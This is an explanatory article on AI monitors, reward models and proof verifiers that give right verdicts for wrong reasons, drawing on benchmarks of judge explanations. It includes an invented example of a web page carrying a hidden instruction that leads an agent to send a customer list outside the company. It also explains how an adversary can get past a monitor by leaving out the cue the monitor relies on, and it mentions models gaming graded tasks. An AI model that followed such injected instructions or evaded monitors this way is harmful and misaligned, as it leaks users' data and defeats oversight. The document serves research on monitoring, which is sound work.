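# Monitors that reach the right verdict for the wrong reason

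## Verdicts, explanations and shortcuts

A monitor is a person, a program or an AI model that judges whether an output, an action or a piece of reasoning is acceptable. Its decision is the verdict, and the reasons it gives are its explanation. A right verdict can come with a wrong explanation. Suppose a company asks an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own, with tools such as a browser and email) to tidy up its supplier records. The agent deletes some duplicate files, as requested. It then opens a supplier's web page, where someone has hidden an instruction to send the company's customer list to an outside address, and it sends the list. A second AI model reads the transcript and flags it as unsafe, on the grounds that the agent deleted files without permission.

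An engineer who trusts that explanation will add a confirmation step for deletions, and the next poisoned web page will work as well as the last one. The example is invented, but its elements are common. *AgentDoG* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2026), a system for monitoring agents, has a category for instructions hidden in web pages, and it treats unauthorised disclosure and over-privileged action as different ways for an agent to fail. In a real case from hardware design, *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had twelve AI models review brief descriptions of circuits against their specifications. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both flagged a circuit with a faulty reset, but they blamed a construct that the design language allows and never mentioned the reset.

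AI companies now rely on such monitors to watch their own models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a layered system. The first layer is a set of probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. After the probes come an AI reviewer, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

### Correct, faithful and plausible explanations

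An explanation is correct if it names the facts about the case that make the verdict right. It is faithful if it names what caused the monitor to reach its verdict. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is correct or faithful. The definitions of faithfulness and plausibility follow *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which criticizes many researchers for conflating the two.

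The customer-list transcript can show how the three come apart. Say the monitor learned its job from old transcripts in which the unsafe ones often contained the word "password". The word turns up in this transcript too, in a harmless login step, and it settles the verdict. The monitor then has to write an explanation, and it might write any of these:

- "The agent sent the customer list to an outside address because a web page told it to." This is correct, and most readers would find it plausible. It is unfaithful, because the monitor would have flagged the transcript even if the agent had sent nothing.
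- "The transcript contains the word 'password'." This is faithful. It is also incorrect, since logging in violates nothing, and few readers would accept it.
- "The agent deleted files without permission." A reader who has not looked up the user's request may well find this plausible. It is neither correct nor faithful.

The explanation about the customer list causes the most trouble for auditors. An auditor who compares it with the facts will accept the explanation, and the monitor will go on flagging harmless logins and missing leaks in which nobody types "password". This can happen simply because the monitor decides first and looks for reasons afterwards. Writing the explanation gives it a second chance to read the case, and a capable model may well find the real violation then.

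Mahmud's standard instructions asked models for the verdict first and the reason second. In 15 responses, a model gave its verdict, worked through the circuit's logic and reached the opposite conclusion. Gemma 4, a Google model, approved a circuit that was supposed to compute the logical function XNOR, then wrote that the circuit computed XOR and was buggy. That explanation is correct, but it cannot have produced the verdict, because it contradicts it. When Mahmud had the models trace the circuit step by step and write the reason before the verdict, they got all 15 cases right. These cases are noticeable because the explanation contradicts the verdict. If the shortcut had happened to give the right verdict, the same late reasoning would have looked like its cause.

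Researchers have warned about this confusion for some time. *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, a 2023 paper on models that answer questions about images, quotes a definition by Camburu that distinguishes a faithful explanation, which describes how the model made its decision, from a sound argument for the answer. The paper concludes that an objectively correct explanation can be unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion by another route.

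Each property must also be measured differently. Someone who knows where the flaw lies can check correctness by comparing the explanation with it. Asking readers is enough to check plausibility. Neither method works for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge faithfulness, because if they already understood the model, they would not need an explanation. Reference answers written by humans don't help either, since they record what the model should have done.

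Even a measurable benefit to users is weak evidence that an explanation reflects how a system decides. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its decisions by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random content words when its decision is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the explanations that highlight content words and would do better at their task, although the highlighting has no connection with how the system decides. Researchers instead have indirect tests, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can disagree from one task or model to the next.

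Plausibility is the easiest of the three for a language model to achieve. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that explanations from large language models (LLMs) are plausible by default, because training on human text rewards answers that sound human. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) says that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model's decision was right. A fluent explanation from an LLM is therefore poor evidence that its verdict is right, and even poorer evidence of how it reached that verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the program's real reasoning. They write that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful.

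They also doubt that any explanation is completely faithful. An explanation approximates a much more complicated process, so it loses some detail, and the two will differ on some inputs. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which is the sensible way to read the word below.

### Shortcut learning

The word "password" in the example is a shortcut, a feature that occurs with the right verdict in the data at hand but does not make it right. The idea in its present form comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which collected a range of odd failures by neural networks and argued that many of them were the same failure. Geirhos and colleagues did not think the problem was new. Older names for related problems include dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching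 its questioner.

Their simplest demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network trained on these pictures did very well at telling stars from moons in new pictures laid out the same way. But it had learned to use position and ignore shape, so when the experimenters broke the link between the two, it did no better than random guessing.

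The earlier test could not have revealed this, because those pictures can be sorted by shape alone, by position alone, or by the number of white pixels alone (the moons are smaller). Nothing in the training data indicates that people intended shape to be the rule.

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested sets. Of all possible rules, only some fit the training data. Of those, only some also work on new data from the same source; the rest have memorised the training examples. Shortcuts are the rules that pass both tests but fail when the data change systematically. Machine learning researchers commonly make a test set by randomly splitting one pool of data, so it has the same quirks as the training set and a shortcut passes easily. The failure appears only under distribution shift, a difference between the cases a monitor was trained or tested on and those it is later used on.

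One of their examples is effectively a monitor. A program detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that appears on the scan, but had learned little about pneumonia. Because pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others, knowing the hospital was enough for a reasonably good prediction.

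Animals do something similar. Rats in one laboratory found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. They had seemed to be telling apart subtle shades of colour, which was strange given their poor colour vision.

Geirhos and colleagues see no sign that shortcuts disappear as datasets grow. Many shortcuts reflect real regularities in the world. Cows usually stand on grass, so a network that has learned to identify them by the grass will be right about most photographs of cows but wrong about a photograph of a cow on a beach.

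LLM judges also take shortcuts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines how judge models reach a verdict on an answer after reading a proposer's case for it and, in some formats, a critic's response. One judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, checked the answer itself when there was no agreement between debaters to rely on. When it could read opening statements from both the proposer and the critic, it tended to skip the checking, even when its verdict was correct. Agreement between two debaters is often a good sign, so it is a useful shortcut, but it doesn't help when both debaters are wrong.

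### How a test can rank two monitors wrongly

A small calculation shows how much a shortcut can distort a comparison between monitors. Suppose a test has 100 bad cases and 100 clean ones. Monitor A flags any case that contains a certain cue, which appears in 95% of the bad cases and 5% of the clean ones. Monitor B looks for the violation itself. It finds 90% of the violations and passes 90% of the clean cases. Now suppose the cases change so that the cue appears in half of the bad cases and half of the clean ones.

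| | Monitor A (uses the cue) | Monitor B (finds the violation) |
|---|---|---|
| Original test: bad cases flagged | 95 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Original test: clean cases passed | 95 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Original test: accuracy | 95% | 90% |
| After the change: bad cases flagged | 50 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| After the change: clean cases passed | 50 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| After the change: accuracy | 50% | 90% |

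Anyone choosing by the original test would pick monitor A, which does no better than chance when the cue is equally common in bad and clean cases. With classes of equal size, monitor A's accuracy is 50% plus half the gap between how often the cue appears in bad cases and how often it appears in clean ones. The original gap is 90 percentage points, which gives 95%. When the gap is zero, the accuracy is 50%, whether the cue appears in half the cases or any other share of them.

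Monitor A also loses its lead under a less drastic change, once the gap shrinks to 80 points. This happens, for example, when the cue appears in 90% of bad cases and 10% of clean ones. Most people would hardly notice such a change in their data.

An adversary can cause more errors than chance would. An adversarial case is one that someone has altered or chosen to make the monitor err, and a person who discovers monitor A's cue can leave it out. Monitor A then misses all 100 bad cases but still passes 95 of the clean ones, so its accuracy is 47.5%, which understates the failure. To get past monitor B, the adversary would have to disguise the violation itself, which is usually more work.

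The calculation generously assumes, though, that Monitor B stays 90% accurate. A real monitor that looks for violations can still lose accuracy when it encounters unfamiliar tools, longer transcripts or new kinds of violation. The calculation shows that the wrong monitor can score higher on a test of verdicts. Experiments are needed to find out how often real monitors resemble A, and whether those that resemble B stay accurate when the cases change.

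### How much a right verdict proves

Most monitors choose between two options, such as flag and pass, so they can easily be right by luck. Geirhos and colleagues make a similar point about schools. Their fictional pupil Bob learns the chapter on Hannibal by rote while Alice tries to understand it, and Bob does better when the exam asks whether Hannibal had 19, 34 or 40 elephants. They note that, according to education research, this kind of surface learning helps on typical multiple-choice exams.

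The size of the effect is easy to derive. Suppose a judge understands a share k of the cases and always gets those right. On the remaining share, 1 − k, it guesses among m equally likely options and is right one time in m. Its correct verdicts then come from two places:

- k from understanding
- (1 − k)/m from lucky guesses

The share of correct verdicts with no valid reason behind them is the lucky part divided by the total, (1 − k)/m divided by k + (1 − k)/m. Multiplying top and bottom by m gives

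(1 − k) / (1 + (m − 1)k).

For a judge that understands half the cases, k is 0.5. With two options the formula gives 0.5/1.5, so one correct verdict in three is reached without understanding. With 100 options it gives 0.5/50.5, or about 1%. The judge understands half the cases either way, but a correct verdict is stronger evidence of understanding when there are more options.

This is the case for asking a monitor to localise a problem, that is, to say where the error or violation is as well as that there is one. A monitor that has to point to one line in a hundred will seldom succeed by luck. Asking for the type of violation helps too. *AgentDoG* comes with a benchmark that gives each unsafe transcript three labels: the source of the risk (from a list of 8), the way the agent failed (from 14) and the resulting harm (from 10). If a judge understands half the transcripts and guesses on the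 rest, about 7% of its right answers about how the agent failed are luck. If it has to get all three labels right, there are 1,120 possible combinations, and less than 0.1% of its right answers are luck. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) also separates verdict from diagnosis, using a larger set of 1,000 transcripts.

The formula assumes blind guessing, but real monitors seldom do that. They may instead use a shortcut in cases they do not understand, and a good shortcut is right far more often than one time in m. If the judge with k = 0.5 uses monitor A's cue for the cases it does not understand and gets 95% of them right, its accuracy rises to 97.5%, but nearly half of its correct verdicts lack a valid reason. Adding more options does not solve this problem by itself, because a shortcut can point to a line of code or a type of violation just as it can point to "flag".

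Flagging too readily has a similar effect. A monitor that flags everything it does not understand will catch every bad case, but if it understands only half of them, it will catch the other half without identifying what is wrong. Mahmud looked for this among the circuit reviewers, some of which rejected more than half of all correct circuits. Across all twelve models, 94% of the correct flags still named the real defect, but the results varied considerably between models. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, flagged 74% of the buggy circuits and correctly explained only 41% of them.

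### What monitor benchmarks measure

Benchmarks for AI monitors can leave explanations out of the score. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 LLMs as monitors on 3,010 samples of question answering, coding and reasoning. Half the samples contain misbehaviour, such as insecure code, giving in to a user's wrong suggestion, or gaming the way a task is graded, and each of these has a harmless counterpart. The benchmark reports two numbers for each monitor: the share of misbehaving samples it passes (the miss rate) and the share of harmless samples it flags (the false alarm rate).

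The miss rate and the false alarm rate both measure the verdict. On the original test in the example above, both rates would be 5% for monitor A and 10% for monitor B, so monitor A would do better on both.

Yang and colleagues collected explanations in part of their study. One of their two prompts told the monitor to name the category of misbehaviour and quote the passages that proved it. They wanted to see whether asking for evidence changed the verdicts, and it did. On open violations of safety rules, the monitors missed less but raised many more false alarms. The researchers suggest that having to provide evidence may have led the monitors to over-interpret the text. The paper lists localising and attributing misbehaviour among the things it does not test, so the study did not check whether the quoted passages contained the actual misbehaviour.

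The same study shows a clear case of distribution shift. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to recognise insecure code, and its miss rate on that kind of misbehaviour fell from 59% to zero, with only 3% false alarms. But it missed 86% of coding samples where a model had gamed the task. Training on the full range of data still left a 70% miss rate on gaming, compared with 49% before any of this training. One would expect these results if the monitor had learned shortcuts that work for one type of misbehaviour and fail for another, but also if it had learned good reasons for calling code insecure that have no bearing on whether someone is gaming a test. Miss rates and false alarm rates cannot distinguish these possibilities, which would require examining the explanations and what drove the verdicts. When the cases change or someone tries to fool the monitor, do monitors with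 correct explanations hold up better than those that only got the verdict right?

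## Reward models that prefer the better answer for superficial reasons

Reward models are a good place to look for an answer, because a model trained on their verdicts will pick up any shortcut they take. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. A second model then learns to write answers that the reward model rates highly, so if the reward model favours emoji, the second model will learn to use them.

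Early reward models produced only a score. A generative reward model is a language model that writes out its reasons before giving a verdict, so researchers can compare those reasons with the ones people give. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 19 language models in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* and found that some often chose the same answer as people but missed most of the faults people noticed.

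### How MetaJudge compares reasons

Wang and colleagues' four-step procedure, MetaJudge, starts from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compare two answers to the same request and explain their preference.

1. GPT-5 splits the experts' comments into separate points, which the paper calls atomic. It keeps specific faults, merges duplicates and drops vague remarks. The researchers kept 1,000 comparisons, each with three to seven points and 4.4 on average.
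2. The model under test reads the request and both answers. It lists its own reasons, most important first, and then gives its verdict. Every model has to list the same number of reasons, such as five.
3. Another language model looks for each human point in this list and scores the match between 0 and 1. A reason too vague to locate the problem scores 0.
4. Each of the model's reasons can match only one human point, so a single broad reason can't earn credit for several. Of all the possible pairings, the one with the highest total counts.

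If the experts made n points and the best pairing has a total score of S, the model scores S/n for that case. The model's rationale consistency is its average score over all cases. It measures recall, the proportion of the experts' points that the model also made.

One of the cases is a request for advertisements. The user wanted "powerful ads" for something called Tips, with the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress, and set a "count limit" of 100. Answer A offered four slogans with hashtags. Answer B offered three, under a heading announcing that they were under 100 characters. The experts preferred B, and their comments came down to four points:

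- A never names the product.
- A uses hashtags, which don't suit an advertisement.
- A goes over 100 characters.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, also chose B. o3-mini's reasons were that B described its ads as under 100 characters, that the emoji made them more appealing and that B labelled its options clearly. None of these matches an expert's point, so o3-mini scored 0 of 4. o3 wrote that A broke the limit, that A never mentioned Tips and that B left out playing in advance. It missed only the hashtags and scored 3 of 4.

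A test that scored only the verdicts would mark both models correct here. But o3-mini accepted B's heading without counting any characters, so a model trained on its verdicts could learn to put the same heading above an ad of any length.

Of the 19 models, those with more accurate verdicts generally gave better reasons, though there were large exceptions. o3-mini chose the experts' preferred answer about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash was about as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro but gave substantially worse reasons. Even the best models, including GPT-5, reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. These were the leading models of the time, and newer ones may do better.

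Wang and colleagues call this gap "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, the phrase usually means that a model with other goals pretends to share its developers' goals during training. These experiments provide no evidence of pretence. Because o3-mini gave poor reasons openly, "right verdict, wrong reasons" is an adequate description.

### What the score leaves out

The researchers checked whether the scores depended on their choice of matching model. Replacing Qwen3 Plus with DeepSeek-R1 made almost no difference (R² = 0.983). They also tried 207 creative-writing comparisons with a different group of annotators, and the models ranked in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.85 (1 would mean an identical order). The scores are therefore repeatable, but it is harder to establish whether a high score means correct reasons.

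A model gets credit only for faults that the experts mentioned and GPT-5 kept. In one case, a user insisted that "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. One expert said that his first name was Douglas, and Douglas Hurd was indeed one of Thatcher's ministers. Neither answer had identified him, but GPT-5 discarded the remark as extraneous, so a judge that pointed out the same mistake would get no credit for it.

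The experts' points can also be debatable. The request for ads does not specify whether the limit of 100 means characters or words. Answer A's first slogan has 95 characters without its hashtags and 119 with them.

A low score can therefore mean that a judge missed the important faults or that it named other valid ones. Nobody can tell how far a score of 0.4 falls short of human performance without knowing how much of one expert's list a second expert would reproduce. A high score also doesn't show that the judge reached its verdict for the reasons it gave.

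### Training judges on their reasons

Wang and colleagues next trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, as judges. They trained each model in two ways that differed only in the reward. In outcome-only training, the judge received a reward of 1 if its verdict matched the experts' verdict and 0 otherwise. In the combined version, the researchers multiplied this reward by a score for the judge's reasons, so the judge got no reward unless it reached the right verdict and gave at least one of the experts' reasons.

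The score for reasons is average precision, a measure from research on search engines. For each reason in the judge's list that matches a human point, it computes the share of reasons up to and including that one that match. The score is the sum of these shares divided by the number of human points. Suppose the experts made four points and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. The shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and the score is 0.42. If the matching reasons had come fourth and fifth, the shares would be 1/4 and 2/5, and the score would be 0.16.

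This encourages a judge to put the important reasons first but does not penalise extra reasons at the end of the list. During training, the researchers set no limit on the number of reasons.

| | Before training | Outcome-only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that only praise one answer | 18% | 62% | 0.05% |
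| RM-Bench accuracy, 14B model | | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| RM-Bench accuracy, 30B model | | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| JudgeBench accuracy, 14B model | | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| JudgeBench accuracy, 30B model | | 75.7% | 82.0% |

Outcome-only training made the reasons worse. The judges cited evidence less often and made more remarks such as "Response B is more detailed", and the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other more than tripled. The researchers suggest the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. They also think checking evidence takes more work and adds little to the reward when an easier cue gives nearly the same verdicts.

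The near-disappearance of one-sided praise under combined training is weaker evidence than the rise to 62% under outcome-only training. In combined training, praise could never earn reward, because GPT-5 kept only the faults when it split up the experts' comments. Outcome-only training did not reward or penalise any kind of reason.

Combined training improved the reasons much less outside the original dataset. On creative writing, rationale consistency rose only from 0.24 to 0.25. The two trained judges differ there mostly because outcome-only training lowered consistency.

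The researchers also tried rewarding only the reasons. This failed because the judge learned to list reasons that earned credit and then gave verdicts that contradicted them.

### Did correct reasons make the judges more accurate?

During training, judges trained on reasons and outcome-only judges earned almost the same reward for their verdicts. Both were then tested on new cases from two benchmarks outside HelpSteer3. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices subtle differences and resists attractive style, and JudgeBench has difficult questions of knowledge and reasoning. The judges trained on reasons were 2 to 9 percentage points more accurate, as one would expect if the outcome-only judges had learned more shortcuts.

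Wang and colleagues also used each version of the 30B judge to train another model with RLHF, then tested the resulting models on Arena Hard v2. On creative writing, the model trained with the outcome-only judge scored 62.0%, and the one trained with the other judge scored 69.1%. On hard prompts, the scores were 19.1% and 21.2%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The researchers think the gain was larger on creative writing because those requests often contain requirements, such as strict word limits, that a careless judge overlooks.

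But for each pair of answers, one judge learned only from the experts' preference, while the other also had about four specific points about what was wrong. Those points show a judge what to look for, such as a missing product name, which could improve its verdicts whether or not it gave correct reasons. The comparison shows that detailed human feedback is useful, but it does not isolate the effect of correct reasons.

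A fairer experiment would give the outcome-only judge a similar amount of extra human feedback in another form, such as more labelled pairs or separate ratings for accuracy and format. Another group of judges could be trained on equally specific reasons matched to the wrong cases. If that group improved as much, the gain would have little to do with whether the reasons were correct.

The gains were also uneven. On JudgeBench, the 30B model's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 95.2% on code but stayed at 82.1% on mathematics. HelpSteer3 contains code, so the judge may simply have learned more about checking code from the experts' comments.

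### How often right verdicts have flawed reasons

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), another team at Alibaba, measured the gap as a percentage of verdicts in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They compared judges' critiques with human critiques on HelpSteer3, and counted a critique as flawed if it was wrong or if it was accurate but about something minor. In one example, a judge prefers the better of two answers about the French Revolution for its structure and says that both are factually correct. The human annotator says that the worse answer contains historical errors.

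The rate of right verdicts with flawed critiques was 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter reward model. When the researchers had models solve mathematics problems instead, right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare.

The paper is not entirely consistent about whether these are percentages of all verdicts or of right ones. Elsewhere it describes the same quantity as the probability of a flawed critique given a right verdict, which makes them percentages of right verdicts. The introduction also refers to right verdicts but gives a range of 20–30%, which would exclude two of the three models. That range may instead be a percentage of all verdicts, since multiplying each figure by the model's accuracy on HelpSteer3 gives 21%, 27% and 29%.

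If they are shares of right verdicts, every 100 verdicts break down as follows.

| Judge | Right, sound critique | Right, flawed critique | Wrong | Accuracy without a sound critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61 | 21 | 18 | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53 | 27 | 20 | 58% |
| RM-R1 (7B) | 36 | 29 | 35 | 45% |

The last column is calculated on the assumption that wrong verdicts come with flawed critiques, and Zongqi Wang and colleagues found that they almost always did. Judges without a sound critique were right about half the time, which is the rate the guessing formula uses for two options. A math problem with a numerical answer has far more possible answers, so a bad method seldom produces the right one.

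This makes blind guessing a plausible explanation for many of the lucky verdicts, since a good shortcut should do much better than 50%. But a shortcut that works on easy pairs and fails on close ones could also explain the figures, because the judges probably gave sound critiques for most of the easy pairs. The measurement is also imperfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the critiques, including its own, and its method agreed with human labels on 45 of 49 test examples.

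*R-Align* (2026) found the same problem and called it "spurious correctness". For a reward model called RRM-32B, the rates were 59.0% on HelpSteer3, 36.7% on RewardBench2 and 62.4% on PPE-Preference. Qwen3-14B, a smaller general-purpose model, had rates of 40.0%, 20.1% and 36.9%. The paper suggests that such judges make RLHF unstable, because the model learning from them can exploit the superficial cues they reward. The percentages differ widely between papers for similar tasks, which shows how much they depend on what each team accepts as a sound reason.

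### A second training experiment

Zongqi Wang and colleagues also trained judges on their reasons, with a more lenient reward. The judge received 1 for any correct verdict, plus a bonus if its critique matched the human one closely enough, and nothing for a wrong verdict, however good its critique was.

Their 7B judge did better with the bonus than without it on all seven benchmarks, six of which did not supply the human critiques. The paper reports an average accuracy of 64.8% with the bonus and 61.6% without it. But the seven scores for the judge with the bonus average 63.4%, so the gain is about 2 percentage points instead of 3. As in the earlier experiment, the judge with the bonus also received more human information.

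The outcome-only judge again used more generic praise, such as "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful", while the judge trained with critiques used more words such as "incorrect" and "unrelated". Two teams using different rewards found similar changes in the reasons judges gave.

Rewarding the judge for its reasons gave it new ways to exploit the reward. When the researchers rewarded recall, the share of human criticisms that the judge matched, it wrote far too many criticisms. They switched to a measure that also penalises irrelevant points, but after long training the judge began repeating the same criticism. The instructions for comparing critiques now begin with a check for repetition.

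Human critiques are expensive, so the team trained another model, MetaRM, to predict the reward for pairs that had no human critique. A fixed version of MetaRM became less accurate as the judge's style changed during training. Updating it at every step prevented this. Distribution shift can therefore also affect a model that checks explanations.

Checking an explanation is even harder without a human example to compare it with. When Zongqi Wang and colleagues simply asked models whether a critique was correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers matched the human labels on 73% of the 49 examples, GPT-5 mini's on 49%, and GPT-4o mini's on 27%.

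### Penalising invented errors in proofs

A verifier's reasons are easier to check when it grades mathematical proofs, since experts can usually agree on whether an alleged error exists. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier to find problems in a proof and score it 1 if it was sound, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. In the initial training, the verifier's reward depended on how close its score was to an expert's, provided that it followed the required format.

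A verifier could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the errors it listed were made up.

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second verifier, which they call a meta-verifier. They trained it on expert ratings of the original verifier's analyses to judge whether the alleged errors existed and whether they justified the score. They then retrained the original verifier and multiplied its reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so it could no longer get a high reward for an analysis with invented errors.

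On proofs set aside for validation, which came from the same source as the training data, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. Testing both verifiers on unfamiliar kinds of proof would show whether the better analyses make the scores more accurate there.

The quality figure should be treated with some caution because it comes from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had just been trained to score well with that same model. The verifier might have learned to get high scores in ways that experts would reject.

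Better explanations were useful even without more accurate scores. The system's proof-writing model uses the verifier's comments to revise its work, so an invented error would lead it to change a step that was already sound. The researchers also labelled new proofs by running the verifier several times on each one and accepting a low score only if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses behind it. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments.

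The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Those results depend on the whole system and a large amount of computation, so they can't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

### Do judges that name the error stay accurate?

In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the same seven judges on their explanations and their resistance to changing conditions. GPT-4o wrote 2,092 pairs of answers to questions in fields such as medicine, law and mathematics. One answer in each pair was correct, and the other contained a planted error: an invented fact, a reversed piece of logic, an overclaim or a missing qualification.

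They took 100 right verdicts from each judge and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether the explanation named the planted error. Claude accepted 622 of the 700 explanations (89%). A human annotator reviewed all 78 rejected explanations and thought 10 had named the error, and agreed with Claude on all 42 accepted explanations in the sample. Counting those 10 raises the total to 632 (90%), but the annotator could see Claude's answers and may have been swayed by them.

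This result is much better than those of the earlier studies. The pairs were fairly easy for most of the judges, and each had one definite error. In HelpSteer3, by contrast, both answers are imperfect, and people may have several reasons for preferring one and disagree about which matters most. The judges' explanations were less reliable on a harder set of 245 pairs, each of which had fooled at least one judge.

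On the full set, judges that named more errors also tended to do better when Li and colleagues swapped the order of the answers (rank correlation 0.85) or padded the wrong answer to about twice its length (0.90). But a judge passed these tests only if it was right both before and after the change. A more capable judge will do better on such tests and also find more errors, so the correlations may reflect general ability.

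The accuracy each judge loses when the test changes is more informative, and the study includes two such changes. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote new errors for 200 of the questions, and these proved harder to detect. In the other, the judges moved from JudgeBench to JudgeBench-Pro, an adversarial version whose pairs exploit judges' biases. The table compares the average losses, in percentage points, with how often each judge named the error on the hard set. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

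| Judge | Right verdicts naming the error, hard set | Loss with Claude's errors | Loss on adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% (75–100) | 16.0 | 47.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% (57–100) | 9.7 | 30.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% (50–100) | 13.3 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 75% (25–100) | 24.4 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4o | 67% (33–100) | 24.2 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% (23–77) | 24.8 | 24.7 |
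| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% (11–78) | 12.0 | 15.6 |

How often a judge named the error had no consistent relationship with how much accuracy it lost. Judges that named the error more often lost slightly less accuracy on Claude's errors (rank correlation −0.29) but more on the adversarial pairs (0.50). Claude Haiku 4.5 named the error most often and lost the most accuracy, while Gemini 2.5 Flash named it least often and lost relatively little. With only seven judges and wide confidence intervals, both correlations could easily be due to chance.

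Comparing cases within one judge would answer the question better than comparing different judges, which differ in many respects besides their explanations. Researchers could separate a judge's correct verdicts into those where it named the error and those where it did not, then see which stay correct when the same answers are reworded or padded. Li and colleagues already have reworded and padded versions of every pair and are releasing the judges' individual responses, so much of the material for this test exists.

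## Reviewers who check the answer instead of the argument

The judges in the last section compared two answers, while a reviewer of reasoning reads one worked solution and decides whether its steps are valid. A reviewer who knows the right answer can flag any solution with a wrong final answer without reading it, because it must contain a mistake. This shortcut fails when a solution reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. Those solutions matter for AI safety because a model that games a test or sabotages a task can also produce an acceptable result by improper means.

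### Noticing a flaw and naming it

Scalable oversight methods help people or weaker models check the work of more capable ones. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) observed that studies of these methods mostly measure whether judges reach the right decision about a solution. Far fewer measure whether judges find the real flaw, partly because expert labels for errors in long reasoning are expensive. The researchers argue that without this information, we can be less confident that a method will work on new problems.

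They built five datasets of solutions with expert comments on the errors:

- 319 hard medical exam questions with answers by GPT-4. Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each.
- 191 graduate-level science questions, each with a correct solution and a deceptive one. Experts revised most of the deceptive solutions to make the errors subtler.
- 95 questions that require a theorem, mostly from mathematics and the sciences, each with a correct solution and a corrupted one.
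- 648 programming problems, each with a proposed program and arguments for and against it.
- 452 arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, with comments on individual sentences.

Models had to say whether a solution was correct or flawed and describe any error they found. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared their descriptions with the experts'. On the science questions, GPT-4o and o3-mini scored almost the same on their verdicts (0.69 and 0.70 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall). But GPT-4o named the first error in only 41% of the flawed solutions, compared with 62% for o3-mini. Recchia and colleagues conclude that recognising a flawed solution and identifying its flaw are distinct abilities.

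Part of that difference has a simpler cause, which is that a model can't name the error in a solution it has passed. The last column of the table separates out this effect by dividing the third column by the first, assuming that models got no credit for solutions they passed.

| Model, science questions | Flawed solutions flagged | Correct solutions flagged | First error named | Right flags that named it |
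|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 42% | 65% | 71% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 45% | 62% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 62% | 53% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 34% | 41% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 46% | 31% | 46% |

GPT-4o missed a quarter of the flawed solutions, which explains about half of its deficit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught nearly every flawed solution but also flagged 62% of the correct ones, so it would probably have flagged many of the flawed solutions even if they had been correct.

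A mismatch is not always a model error, because experts and models can reasonably disagree about which misleading statement is the first false one. In the published version of the work, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) showed o3 the correct and deceptive solutions side by side, and it still named the same first error as the experts only 79% of the time.

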